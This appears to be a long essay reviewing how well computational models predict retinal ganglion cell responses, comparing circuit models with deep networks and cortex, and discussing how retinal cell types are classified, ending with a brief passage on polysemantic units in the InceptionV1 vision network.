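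The retina is self-contained, so a ganglion cell's spikes must be explained by the light and the retina itself. If a model's prediction fails, whatever the model left out must be somewhere in tissue half a millimetre thick. In most other parts of the nervous system, it could also be in a distant region that nobody was recording from.

With the retina in a dish, an experimenter can project images straight onto it, reach its inner layers with electrodes, and add drugs that block particular synapses. Enroth-Cugell and Robson worked on living cats. They had to infuse muscle relaxant continuously to keep the eyes from moving, and still found it hard to hold the eye and the display steady enough to study the finer stationary gratings. Their set-up could not have lit a single chosen cone, since neighbouring cones are only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart. But both the X/Y distinction and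 the subunits were discovered in living cats, so the dish mattered less for reaching the central idea than for identifying the cell responsible.

Controlling the input lets researchers choose stimuli on which rival models disagree. Freeman and colleagues compared their subunit model with a model that had a single linear filter and one output curve. Over a long run of random noise, the subunit model explained only about 18 per cent more of the variation than its rival. On the stimuli for which the two models' predictions differed most, it explained about 92 per cent more. Most random patterns drive the cones too weakly and too evenly to separate the models, so a researcher who could not choose the stimuli might have concluded that the subunits hardly mattered.

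In most of the brain, a neuron's inputs are spikes from other neurons, which are much harder to control than light. Meister expects optogenetics, which genetically modifies chosen neurons to make them sensitive to light, to make these inputs easier to control. Researchers have already used patterns of light to drive the inputs of the olfactory bulb, the first brain area to process smell, and he thinks this should help them build a quantitative model of it.

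Electrode arrays let researchers record many more cells from a single retina. Enroth-Cugell and Robson collected 128 fibres from thirteen cats and set many of their thresholds by ear, lowering the contrast until they could barely hear the firing rate rise and fall over a loudspeaker. With arrays, Freeman and colleagues recorded as many as 104 OFF midget cells in one retina. When an array records most of the cells of one type in a patch, researchers can see the regular mosaic they form and identify the type before modelling it. They can also test whether one model fits the whole population, rather than just the few cells that were easiest to record.

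Because the retina has few stages, an odd result has few possible explanations. When a ganglion cell responds at twice the frequency of a stimulus, the doubling can arise in the photoreceptors, in the bipolar or amacrine cells, at one of a few kinds of synapse, or in the ganglion cell itself. Even with so few candidates, a quarter of a century passed between Hochstein and Shapley's inference and the experiments that pointed to bipolar cells.

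Agreement came slowly even under these conditions. By 2005 experimenters had long had isolated retinas, patterned light and electrode arrays, and the subunit model was almost thirty years old, yet Carandini and colleagues still found no simple standard model of the retina. The difference between their conclusion and Meister's must come partly from the work done in the twenty years between them and partly from Carandini and colleagues' stricter test of prediction.

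### The same test further along the pathway

Most of the signals from the retina that serve conscious vision go to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and then to the primary visual cortex, or V1. V1 passes them on to further areas, including V4. Carandini and colleagues reviewed how well models predicted the responses of neurons at each of these stages.

Their usual measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in a neuron's response that the model reproduces. Some of that variation is random, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus. No model could predict this part, so some researchers leave it out and report the share of the *explainable* variance.

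| Stage | Stimulus | How well models did by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | White noise | About 80% of the variance |
| Thalamus | Cartoon and film from a cat's head | No overall percentage; timing mostly right, size of response often wrong |
| V1 | Film imitating the view of a moving eye | About 35–40% of the explainable variance |
| V4 | Rapid series of natural images | About 10% of the explainable variance |

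The decline is steep, but the rows are not strictly comparable, as Carandini and colleagues warned. The retina had the easiest test. In their example, a model of a guinea pig ganglion cell explained 81 per cent of the variance in the cell's response to new noise with the same contrast and average brightness as the noise used to fit the model. They expected performance to drop quickly if almost anything about the stimulus changed, because ganglion cells adjust their sensitivity and speed to the contrast. Discounting the random part of the response also raises the cortical figures. Without that correction, a closely related model explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in V1. The order of the stages is probably right, but nobody can tell from these numbers how large the gaps are.

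The types of error are more informative than the percentages. In the thalamus, a simple linear model predicted nearly every burst of activity, and its errors were mostly in the size of the burst. Valerio Mante, one of the contributors, corrected much of this by letting the model's sensitivity vary with brightness and contrast. His model had the same number of free parameters to fit to the film as the linear one, because he had already fixed the others using gratings. In V1, the models missed some events entirely and predicted others that did not happen. Bruno Olshausen, who wrote the most sceptical part of the review, argued that no small adjustment would fix this. He suspected that a model of one V1 neuron would have to include the activity of other neurons recorded at the same time.

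Olshausen also wrote that V1 had a "fairly well agreed on standard model". It consists of linear filtering, then rectification and squaring, then division by the activity of neighbouring neurons. Cortex specialists therefore had a shared formula in 2005, arguably a better established one than retina researchers had, but it didn't account for most of what the neurons do.

How researchers classified neurons may have hidden some of the failures. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had divided V1 neurons into simple cells, whose responses can be predicted from a map of their receptive field, and complex cells, whose responses cannot. David Tolhurst pointed out in the same review that, under a strict reading of this definition, a simple cell has to be reclassified as complex as soon as the prediction fails. No recording could then disprove the theory of simple cells. Other researchers had begun to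 doubt that there were two classes, because the cells they measured seemed to form a continuum.

Olshausen and David Field estimated how much of V1 remained unexplained. They thought experimenters might have missed as much as 60 per cent of its neurons, because searching with a single electrode tends to find the cells that fire often. For the neurons that researchers did study, models explained some 30 to 40 per cent of the response variance under natural conditions. Multiplying 40 per cent of the neurons by at most 40 per cent of the variance gives about 15 per cent explained, which leaves 85 per cent unexplained. The calculation is rough because it counts every missed neuron as wholly unexplained, although some may behave like the familiar ones. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, the slides that accompanied the argument, Olshausen said that admitting the gap "opens the door to new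 theories".

Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, trained convolutional networks to predict the firing of V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques shown 270 natural photographs for a tenth of a second each. Across 355 neurons, the average correlation between predicted and actual firing rates was 0.556, on a scale where 1 is the best that the neurons' own variability allows. Squaring this gives roughly 30 per cent of the explainable variance, similar to the figures from 2005, though the stimuli differ and 270 images are very few for training a network. For neurons that fired more than five times a second, the correlation rose to 0.69. This gives some support to Olshausen and Field's worry about sampling, because a study that recorded mostly active neurons would have made V1 look better understood than it was.

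Much larger recordings have since improved prediction. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. It predicted responses to natural film accurately, adapted to new mice with little extra data, and worked for kinds of stimulus not in its training set, such as moving dots. This is much closer to the test that Carandini and colleagues set. But it has not given researchers a standard model, because the network is too large for a person to reason with and most of its parts do not correspond to identified cells and synapses.

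### What cortex lacks

A V1 neuron's response depends on more than the input from the thalamus. In the studies Olshausen reviewed, other V1 neurons and inputs from outside the thalamus account for some 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the response of a neuron in V1's main input layer. Stimuli beyond a neuron's receptive field can raise or lower its response, and there are far too many possible surroundings to test one by one. Later visual areas also send signals back to V1. In V4, attention changes both how strongly neurons respond and which patterns they prefer, so no one can predict their responses from the image alone.

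Removing the tissue does not solve this problem, because a slice of cortex can survive in a dish but has no eye to supply it with images. In a living animal, the experimenter controls the light but has only indirect control over what reaches V1, because the retina and thalamus first transform the signal, partly in nonlinear ways. Electrode arrays work in cortex, as the macaque recordings show. But V1 has roughly a billion neurons, by Meister's figure, to process the output of a million optic nerve fibres, and researchers have not been able to sort them into types as securely as the retina's mosaics let them sort retinal cells.

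The fruit fly offers another comparison, because anatomists have mapped the wiring of its visual system in detail. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes an artificial network built with the measured connections among 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion pathways. The map did not give the electrical properties of the cells or synapses, so the researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in film. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, yet the network's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

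That result shows how much a wiring map can contribute, but the fly's visual system also has known cell types, a circuit that repeats across the eye, and light as its input. The map might have been much less useful without these features.

A few cases like these cannot prove which condition was decisive. The retina has all of the advantages and V1 has few, so comparing the two does not rule any of them out. The thalamus falls in between. Experimenters study it in living animals, and it receives signals from the cortex as well as the eye, yet a linear model predicts nearly every event in its responses. This suggests that a neuron's closeness to the light matters more for prediction than isolation in a dish. The evidence is weak, though, because thalamic cells inherit much of their behaviour from the retina and so are hardly an independent case. The olfactory bulb could become a better one,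 since it is studied while still connected to the rest of the brain. If control over its inputs leads to a standard model there, self-containment was probably not essential.

### Approaches that retinal research did without

Meister also lists four ideas, popular elsewhere in neuroscience, that contributed little to understanding the retina. The first is that neurons compute by oscillating. When he started his first job, a senior professor told him that the retina was an array of coupled oscillators that performed a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. In the 1990s, researchers reported that neurons in the cat's visual cortex oscillated in step when they represented the same object, and some thought this was how the brain kept the object's features together. Others later traced the oscillations to the retina and eventually to the anaesthetic; they do not occur in awake animals.

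Meister is equally sceptical of attempts to assign each cell type its own function. Horizontal cells sharpen spatial contrast, but they are also essential for processing colour. One kind of amacrine cell, called A2, drives certain bipolar cells in dim light, and those bipolar cells drive it in bright light, so the direction of cause and effect depends on the light level. Meister concludes that the circuit works as a whole. His article does contain a partial exception, a type of mouse ganglion cell that responds to slow movement of the image and sends its signals to the brain areas that steady the eyes. His conclusion seems to hold better for the retina's internal cells than for its output cells.

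The third approach divides each model neuron into hundreds of compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour. Meister argues that point neurons are enough for most phenomena of interest, though starburst cells and Johnston and Lagnado's account of motion anticipation are exceptions. For less well understood circuits, he therefore advises starting with point neurons and adding detail when they fail.

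Many neuroscientists look for a few hidden variables behind the activity of thousands of neurons. Meister calls this obviously wrong for the retina. Ganglion cells of the same type have receptive fields that barely overlap, so a million fibres carry largely different signals, and two or three variables could not summarize them. He makes the same argument for the early stages of visual cortex and suspects that it applies more widely.

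For areas far from the senses, this is more of a conjecture, based on how implausible it seems that the prefrontal cortex would use a billion neurons to track three variables. It is easier to accept his point about method, that an experiment that varies only a few things can reveal only a few variables, however many neurons it records. Retina researchers would have missed most of what ganglion cells do if their stimuli had varied in only a few ways.

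## How well the retinal model predicts, and what remains disputed

In 2005, a model with a single filter could explain about 80 per cent of the variance in a ganglion cell's response to white noise, but such models do much worse on natural scenes. Researchers have since fitted more elaborate models to natural images and film. The most accurate are often artificial neural networks with many thousands of parameters, and it is unclear how far their success supports the simple circuit that specialists accept.

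### Scoring a prediction

Researchers fit a model to one part of a recording and test it on stimuli they held back. They show each test stimulus several times and average the cell's spikes across repeats to get its firing rate at each moment. The most common score is the correlation between this average and the model's prediction. Correlation ignores overall scale, so a model that predicted half of every firing rate would still get a perfect score of 1.

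Explained variance penalises errors of scale as well. The fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE, also removes the random variation between repeats from both the model's error and the total variance:

FEVE = 1 − (E − σ²) / (V − σ²)

E is the model's mean squared error on single trials, V is the total variance of the single-trial responses, and σ² is the average variance between repeats of the same stimulus. For example, if V is 10, σ² is 4 and E is 7, the model explains 3 units of variance, which is 30 per cent of the total. No model could explain the 4 units that come from differences between repeats, so this model explains half of the 6 units that can be explained.

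For correlations, the usual ceiling is the cell's own reliability. Researchers measure it by splitting the repeats into two sets, averaging each set and correlating the averages. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) used this kind of ceiling, with five to ten repeats, in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They point out that it would rise with more repeats, because the averages would contain less noise. A model near the ceiling for one number of repeats might therefore fall further short in an experiment with more.

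### From one filter to three layers

An LN model has one filter and one output curve. A generalised linear model (GLM) adds feedback from the cell's own recent spikes, so it can represent effects such as a pause after a burst. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (*Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, 2017) compared both with a convolutional network that had three layers of filtering and rectification. They recorded salamander ganglion cells during fine-grained white noise and during natural images that jittered to mimic eye movements. On both stimuli, the network came close to the cells' own reliability, while the LN model and the GLM did substantially worse.

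The LN model's failure on white noise is surprising, given the 80 per cent figure from 2005. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that the size of the squares matters. Many earlier experiments used coarse squares or a uniform flicker, which give neighbouring subunits nearly the same input, so the ganglion cell behaves much as if it had a single filter. Finer squares give the subunits different inputs, and their rectification starts to matter. Some of the LN model's reputation may therefore come from experiments whose stimuli could not reveal its main weakness.

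The network predicted held-out responses better after 25 minutes of data than the LN model did after 60. It also did better when the researchers trained it on white noise and tested it on natural scenes. These results suggest that it had not just memorised its training data, although it had about 150,000 parameters and the simpler models had about 4,000. McIntosh and colleagues expect that its depth and its reuse of the same filters at every position keep it from fitting noise.

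Accuracy improved as layers were added, up to three, and then levelled off. This counts against the simplest version of the standard model, in which bipolar subunits feed a ganglion cell, because that version has the same form as a two-layer network. The result is more consistent with the longer version, which includes amacrine cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose three layers because signals are strongly rectified at three places in the retina: the outputs of bipolar cells, the outputs of amacrine cells and the spikes of ganglion cells. Their network is still wired differently from the retina. Every signal has to pass through the middle layer, whereas real bipolar cells also contact ganglion cells directly, and one unit can excite some targets while inhibiting others, which retinal neurons rarely do.

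McIntosh and colleagues give their correlations only in graphs, but two other groups report averages for both an LN model and a network: Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, and Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024), in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*.

| Recording | Score | LN model | Convolutional network |
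|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, flashed photographs (Goldin and colleagues) | Noise-corrected explained variance | 43% | 60% |
| Axolotl, flashed photographs (Goldin and colleagues) | Noise-corrected explained variance | 48% | 73% |
| Mouse, colour film (Höfling and colleagues) | Correlation | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The first two rows cover only 12 mouse cells and 7 axolotl cells, all with a property that an LN model cannot reproduce, so they probably exaggerate how far the LN model usually falls short. Goldin and colleagues' network had two layers and four filters, so it closely resembles the basic subunit equation. The third row averages over 3,527 cells. That network's correlation ranged from 0.32 for one group of ganglion cells to 0.79 for another, and it was higher than the LN model's in every group.

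Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested their networks on stimuli from decades of physiology experiments. They had trained the networks only on responses to natural images, yet the model cells fired at twice the frequency of a reversing grating, responded sooner to stronger flashes, anticipated a moving bar and fired a synchronised burst when the bar reversed direction. The model cells also reproduced the omitted stimulus response, in which a ganglion cell fires a large burst when a flash is missing from a regular series. Networks trained on white noise did not reproduce this response.

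Meister explains such phenomena with one equation but different parameters for each. Here a single set of weights produced all of them, although the researchers had not fitted it to any. That is better evidence for a common circuit than separate fits would be.

At first, the networks could not distinguish an object's motion from its background's. No object in the training images had moved on its own, so the researchers trained new networks on responses to films of swimming fish, and these networks could tell the two apart. A network could therefore be highly accurate on one set of natural images and still miss some of what the cells do. A model's parameters may also depend on the stimulus because the retina changes. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation to natural stimulus statistics*, compared LN models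 and networks on white noise and naturalistic film and concluded that the primate retina adapts to the statistics of natural scenes.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested whether the network's hidden units resembled real neurons by comparing them with recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other retinas. They matched each cell to the most similar of the network's 16 unit types. The best matches were about as close as the best matches between two recorded cells. Choosing the best of 16 candidates raises any correlation, but the comparison between recorded cells involved a similar choice, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, and some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, where one would expect bipolar cells. The researchers do not claim that each layer corresponds to one class of neuron.

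### Taking a fitted network apart

A network that predicts well may be as hard to understand as the retina. To address this problem, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, analyzed a three-layer retina network of the kind that Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe. They used integrated gradients, a method developed in machine learning to explain the outputs of artificial networks.

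The method measures how much each hidden unit contributes to a response. The researchers start from a plain grey screen and gradually increase the stimulus to full strength, computing along the way how sensitive the response is to each unit. They then multiply each unit's average sensitivity by its activity under the full stimulus to get its contribution. The contributions add up exactly to the response.

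Suppose an excitatory unit *a* reaches 3 at full strength and an inhibitory unit *b* reaches 2, but *b* has an effect only above a threshold of 1. The output is then 3 − (2 − 1) = 2. The output's sensitivity to *a* is always 1, so *a* contributes 3. Its sensitivity to *b* is 0 for the first half of the increase and −1 for the second half, which averages −0.5, so *b* contributes −0.5 × 2 = −1. The contributions sum to the output, 2.

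The network's first layer had 8 unit types at 36 × 36 positions, which makes 10,368 contributions. When the whole screen flashes, every position receives the same input, so Tanaka and colleagues could add up each type's contributions across all positions and keep 8 numbers. For a moving bar, they could add up contributions only along the bar's length, which left 288 numbers. They then built a small model from the two or three unit types with the largest contributions.

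This procedure produced a new explanation for the omitted stimulus response. One earlier theory held that bipolar cells oscillate and adjust their rhythm to the flashes, but recordings from bipolar cells do not show this. Another theory could explain why the start of the burst shifts as the flashes slow down, but not why its peak shifts. Tanaka and colleagues' small model has one OFF pathway, which responds to the regular flashes, and two ON pathways, which produce the burst. One ON pathway peaks early and adds up several past flashes, so it contributes less when the flashes are slower. The other peaks late and responds only to the last flash. The burst therefore peaks later as the flashes slow down.

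Four years later, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, attributed the omitted stimulus response to a different circuit, with at least two OFF pathways and one ON pathway. Part of the difference may be labelling, because Tanaka and colleagues named a pathway by its net effect on the ganglion cell, which depends on the later layers as well as the unit's own filter. The two papers also differ on why strong flashes cause earlier responses. The 2019 model combines fast OFF excitation with slow ON inhibition. In the 2023 analysis, both pathways have excitation and delayed inhibition, which fits better with an experiment in which the effect persisted after a drug blocked the ON pathway.

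Integrated gradients account exactly for what a network does, but they cannot establish that the retina does it the same way. Both papers present their circuit for the omitted stimulus response as a hypothesis for experiments to test. For the other phenomena, earlier physiology already supported broadly similar mechanisms, which gives more reason to trust the reduced models.

### Findings that strain the consensus

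Goldin and colleagues unexpectedly found that some ganglion cells respond more to added light in one image (ON) and to reduced light in another (OFF). They flashed natural photographs at mouse and axolotl retinas, adding a different faint checkerboard each time. They then averaged the checkerboards, weighted by how many spikes each evoked, to find which small changes to a photograph would make a cell fire more. About 14 per cent of mouse cells and 17 per cent of axolotl cells switched between ON and OFF. The true shares may be higher, because they tested each cell with only a few photographs. The finding may refute the standard model, or the model may need only new parameters or an added component.

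A single filter cannot produce such a switch. If a cell's response is N(k·s), where k is the filter and s the image, its sensitivity to small changes in the image is N′(k·s)k. If N is a rising curve, its slope N′ is never negative, so the sensitivity at any point in the image never changes sign. With several subunits, the sensitivity is a weighted sum, Σ wᵢN′(kᵢ·s)kᵢ, and the image determines which subunits are active. More light therefore increases firing in a bright patch, where the ON subunits are active, and decreases it in a dark patch, where the OFF subunits are active.

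The standard equation therefore already allows for the effect, if the cell receives input from both ON and OFF bipolar cells. Goldin and colleagues tested this with a drug that blocks the signal from photoreceptors to ON bipolar cells. Among cells that had switched, only 4 per cent of the ON preferences remained, compared with 26 per cent of the OFF preferences. The loss of so many OFF preferences shows how much the cells had deteriorated over a long experiment, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The finding refutes the LN model for these cells and undermines the habit of labelling a cell ON or OFF from its response to simple stimuli. The standard model needs only suitable parameters to account for it. The cells seem to signal local contrast, which rises both when a bright patch brightens and when a dark patch darkens.

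In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) found that neighbouring ganglion cells can carry much of the same information. They moved photographs across isolated marmoset and mouse retinas along paths the animals' gaze had followed. In the marmoset, the activity of neighbouring ON parasol cells was nearly as correlated as the light falling on them. A single cell could share more than 20 per cent of its information with a neighbour, while OFF midget cells shared much less. ON and OFF parasol cells tended to fire together, although they respond best to opposite changes in light.

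This result counts against Meister's argument that cells of the same type avoid redundant signals because their receptive fields barely overlap. Cells with separate receptive fields can still respond together when a shift of gaze brings edges or texture into both fields. But most of the information each cell carries is unique to it, so the result gives little reason to return to the idea that a few hidden variables could summarise the retina's output.

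The redundancy supports the circuit model. A model with rectified subunits could account for the extra correlation that Karamanlis and colleagues saw when a scene contained fine contrast, while LN models did not reproduce it. The researchers fitted the subunit model to responses to gratings and used it to predict responses to natural film, which is a harder test than predicting responses to more gratings. It predicted responses better than the LN model for most cell types, but not for two types of OFF cell in the mouse. Subunits fitted to OFF parasol and OFF midget cells were about the size of the bipolar cells that probably provide their input. Those fitted to ON midget cells were around 50 micrometres, too large for a single midget bipolar cell, so subunits did not match bipolar cells equally well for every cell type.

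The model needs an added component for some natural images. Yu, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity*, found that macaque ON parasol cells respond like Y cells to reversing gratings but sum light almost linearly in natural images. They trace the difference at least partly to adaptation in the cones. When a grating reverses, the cones that go from a dark bar to a bright one have become more sensitive during the dark bar, and the resulting excitation is too strong for inhibition from the OFF pathway to cancel. When a grating or photograph first appears on a grey screen, the cones all start from the same moderate sensitivity, and excitation and inhibition nearly balance.

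This calls for the same fix that Raval and colleagues used for horizontal cells, adding a cone model before the linear kernel. Results from the two studies of parasol cells also differ on which cells are more nonlinear. Karamanlis and colleagues found stronger rectification in marmoset ON parasol cells than in OFF ones, the reverse of the pattern in macaques. They suggest that differences in species or experimental conditions, such as light level, may explain this. Until the cause is known, modellers cannot safely apply parameters for a cell type in one monkey species to the same type in another.

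Höfling and colleagues used a network to find a previously unknown preference in a known cell type. They trained it on responses of mouse ganglion cells to outdoor footage in green and ultraviolet, the two bands mouse cones detect. They then adjusted random images step by step to make a chosen model cell fire as much as possible. For one type, the transient suppressed-by-contrast cell, the best stimulus became darker in green and brighter in ultraviolet. Experiments on real cells confirmed the preference. In natural footage, this change occurs when the view moves from the ground to the sky, and the researchers suggest that the cells signal to the brain whether the animal is looking at the ground or the sky.

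As written, Meister's equations cannot express this preference, because they use a single value for the light at each point. The input could be extended by giving each bipolar type a separate kernel for each colour, with the rest of the equation unchanged, so the preference does not refute the model. Still, the prediction came from the network. The standard model could not have supplied it without measurements of this cell type's colour inputs, because its equations specify the kind of circuit but not the parameters of each type.

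### Accurate predictions from opaque models

Models that predict about equally well can still differ in ways that matter for understanding the retina. McIntosh and colleagues gave one version of their network a memory of ten seconds. That version learned to adjust its response over several seconds when contrast changed, as real ganglion cells do, but it predicted responses to natural scenes about as well as the version without memory.

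*The openretina Project* (2026) shows how much current retinal modelling relies on such networks. The project offers free software, a common data format and trained models for five public collections of recordings from mice, marmosets, salamanders and axolotls. Each model has a core network that all the recorded cells share and a readout that selects and weights the core's outputs for each cell. For natural film, the models' average FEVE ranges from about 0.45 to 0.71, excluding cells with very noisy responses. The collections differ in species, recording method and number of repeats, so nobody can yet attribute the spread to any one cause.

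These figures seem to conflict with the claim that networks predict nearly as well as the cells' variability allows, partly because errors of scale lower FEVE but not correlation. The ceilings also depend on the number of repeats, and one of the mouse collections has only three. Even allowing for both, the best shared models leave a substantial part of the explainable response unexplained.

One of the project's anonymous reviewers objected that its architecture ignores most of what specialists know about retinal cells and synapses. The reviewer argued that such models make sense for the cortex, where any prediction is a step forward, but that researchers already understand many mechanisms in the retina. As an example, the reviewer cited the project's use of a network to show that a mouse cell called W3 responds to contrast of either sign. The reviewer said that an existing circuit model with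 rectified ON and OFF subunits already made that result obvious and could also predict the cell's responses over time.

Meister reported that his own reviewers used the standard model in the same way, as a baseline for judging a result unsurprising. One more anonymous review is slight evidence of a consensus, but this one is public. The objection is strong for W3 cells, whose circuit was already known, but weaker for Höfling and colleagues' colour-sensitive cells, where the network suggested an experiment that nobody had thought to do.

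A second reviewer warned against reading the network's filters as parts of the retina. Two ganglion cells of the same type may appear to use different filters in the core when a better-constrained model would give them the same filter. The project's developers replied that they would discuss more fully how predictive models can work alongside circuit models. They also plan to add circuit models to the software, which currently focuses on deep networks. Until they do, researchers cannot use its benchmarks to measure how much accuracy they lose by choosing a circuit model that people can understand.

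### Why the retina has so many outputs

The standard model describes how each type of ganglion cell could compute its response, but it does not explain why the retina has these types. The leading explanation, efficient coding theory, starts from the limited capacity of the optic nerve. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so sending each value separately would waste capacity. If three neighbouring points have brightnesses of 100, 101 and 99, subtracting their average leaves only the differences, 0, 1 and −1. Lateral inhibition does something similar when it subtracts the surround from the centre. Filtering over time likewise removes what has not changed since the previous moment.

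The theory can also explain the split into ON and OFF cells. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a single cell type that signalled both brightening and darkening would have to fire steadily at rest to be able to slow down for one of them. Two types that each signal one direction of change can stay nearly silent at rest and so use fewer spikes.

Meister argues that, by this reasoning, the retina should need only two types of ganglion cell, one ON and one OFF, with receptive fields suited to natural scenes. Once these cover the image, another type covering the same area would mostly repeat their information. But the retina has about 40 types. Newer versions of the theory may predict more than two, since Karamanlis and colleagues credit efficient coding with explaining how several cell types emerge. The theory is still far from explaining why there are 40, or why each type responds best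 to particular features.

The redundancy among parasol cells is a separate problem for the theory. Efficient coding allows some redundancy when signals are noisy, because the brain can average several unreliable cells. But the most correlated cells in Karamanlis and colleagues' recordings were also among the most reliable, so averaging them would help least. The researchers leave open the possibility that the redundancy is efficient when several cell types are considered together, for example if parasol cells help correct noise in midget cells.

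Efficient coding remains useful for prediction. *Efficient coding of natural scenes improves neural system identification* (2023) describes a network trained both to predict how mouse retinal cells respond to noise and to encode natural scenes efficiently. Adding the encoding task improved the network's predictions, and natural scenes helped more than scrambled versions of them. The theory evidently gets something right about retinal filters, even if it cannot explain how many there are.

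Meister thinks it may be more useful to ask what the retina discards. He estimates that cones can take in about a billion bits per second, while human perception extracts only about ten. The retina may begin this reduction by computing the features that particular behaviours need and dropping the rest, and it might use a separate ganglion cell type for each feature. The mouse cells that detect slow image motion and help steady the eyes fit this idea, and the cells that distinguish ground from sky may too.

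Other cells fit it less well. Mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, and some of their ganglion cells respond to such shapes. But those cells also respond to objects that flash into view, which do not make mice flee. The brain probably has to combine signals from several types of ganglion cell to tell the two apart, so even a complete list of behaviours might not reveal what each type is for.

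## Cell types in the retina and features in networks

The equations of the retinal model have one set of weights for each type of neuron. Two laboratories can compare those weights only if they sort cells into types in the same way. Retina researchers mostly do, and they can check the types against evidence they did not use to define them. Researchers who study vision networks are still looking for parts that they can sort and check in this way.

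### Why specialists trust the retinal types

Cells of one type are spaced apart across the retina and form a mosaic. Cells of different types are positioned more or less independently, so a ganglion cell's nearest neighbour almost always belongs to another type. Meister counts this spacing among the objective criteria for cell types. A researcher who has sorted cells by their responses to light can check the result by plotting the cells' positions and looking for the spacing, since position wasn't used to sort them.

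The check can reveal that a researcher has lumped two types together, because some cells in the group will sit side by side. It can also reveal that a researcher has split one type in two, because each half will leave holes and its cells will avoid those of the other half. The Eyewire museum, a public collection of mouse ganglion cells reconstructed from electron microscope images, contains a likely case of lumping. Its group 2aw covered the retina much more densely than the other groups, and the museum's compilers suspected that it held at least two types. Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, matched the group to two types, one that prefers horizontal edges and bars and one that prefers vertical ones.

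Keeley, Eglen and Reese (2020) argue in *From random to regular* that mosaics are a less reliable test than many researchers have assumed. The usual measure is the regularity index, the average distance from a cell to its nearest neighbour of the same type divided by the standard deviation of those distances. Points scattered at random score about 1.91, and in many studies, researchers took a significantly higher score as proof of a regular mosaic. But randomly placed cells also score higher than points, because their bodies cannot overlap. In simulations with cell bodies 10 micrometres wide, the index for random placement rose from about 3 to about 9 as cell density increased fivefold.

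The A2 amacrine cell fails the stricter comparison. Published studies call its mosaic regular based on indices between 2.7 and 5.0, but in the four species that Keeley and colleagues examined, random placement of cells of the same size gave similar values. Across eight mosaics in the mouse, they found spacing that ranged from essentially random to notably regular, and they advise researchers to use other evidence to decide whether a population is one type. Regular spacing is therefore good evidence that a population is one type, though its absence does little to rule that out.

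Wiring is a second way to check cell types. Meister cites the finding that every cone in the mouse connects to ten bipolar cells, each of a different type. Behrens, Schubert and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity map of bipolar cells and photoreceptors in the mouse retina*, traced 163 cones and 451 bipolar cells through electron microscope images and found a looser rule. A cone contacted about 12 cone bipolar cells on average, including at least one from each of six types. Four other types contacted fewer than half of the cones within reach, and one of them, called X, contacted only about a fifth. But these exceptions still follow type, because the cells that skip cones also differ from the others in shape and in the depth of their output branches.

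The third kind of evidence is agreement between methods. Goetz and colleagues recorded 1,859 mouse ganglion cells one at a time while flashing spots of 12 sizes at the centre of each cell's receptive field. They sorted the cells by hand into 42 types, using moving bars and gratings to separate cells that prefer different directions or orientations. They then filled some cells with dye to see their shape and drew out the contents of others to measure which genes were active. In 30 of the 32 types with at least two traced cells, cells of the same type were more alike in shape than cells in the sample were on average. This is a weak test, but ten types were more than ten times as compact as the sample. Many of the 103 cells with usable gene readings also fell into the clusters that an earlier survey of 35,699 cells had found from genes alone.

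Another laboratory could not yet identify all 42 types from responses to the flashed spots. Goetz and colleagues trained a program to classify cells this way, after merging types that differ only in preferred direction or orientation, which left 34. The program assigned 59 per cent of held-out cells to the right type, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing, but it never correctly identified cells of nine types. The researchers attribute this to having few examples of rare types, and they have put the data and the program online for others to extend.

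Specialists still disagree about how many types of ganglion cell the mouse retina has. Some studies find three types of ON direction-selective cell, and another finds four. One type makes up nearly 6 per cent of the cells in the Eyewire museum and forms a convincing mosaic, but Goetz and colleagues never identified it in thousands of recordings, perhaps because it does not respond to simple spots. *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina*, which pools gene-expression data from 77,900 ganglion cells, recovers all 45 types from earlier gene-expression studies and splits two of them further. One split separates cells that prefer upward motion from cells that prefer downward motion, a distinction physiologists had already made.

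The primate list is less certain. *Human pluripotent stem cell-derived retinal ganglion cells*, a review, gives about 18 types and notes that a cell's shape changes with its distance from the fovea, which makes it hard to sort cells by shape. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* leaves open whether primates really have far fewer types than mice or whether anatomists have missed many. Researchers in these disputes disagree about how many types there are and which ones to split, but none of them doubts that the types exist, and they have several independent ways to settle each case.

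### Neurons as parts of a network

Identifying a neuron in an artificial network is easy. Anyone who downloads InceptionV1 can find unit 55 of layer 4e, and it will be the same unit in every laboratory. Describing what the unit detects is harder, because it responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite it strongly, but found no common feature that would explain the response. Two researchers, one who had tested the unit only on animals and one who had tested it only on vehicles, would both describe it accurately and still disagree.

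Such units also make connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately.

Listing neurons can also leave out features that the network represents. InceptionV1 spreads its car signal over dog units in one layer, so a neuron-by-neuron list of that layer would include many dog detectors but no car detector.

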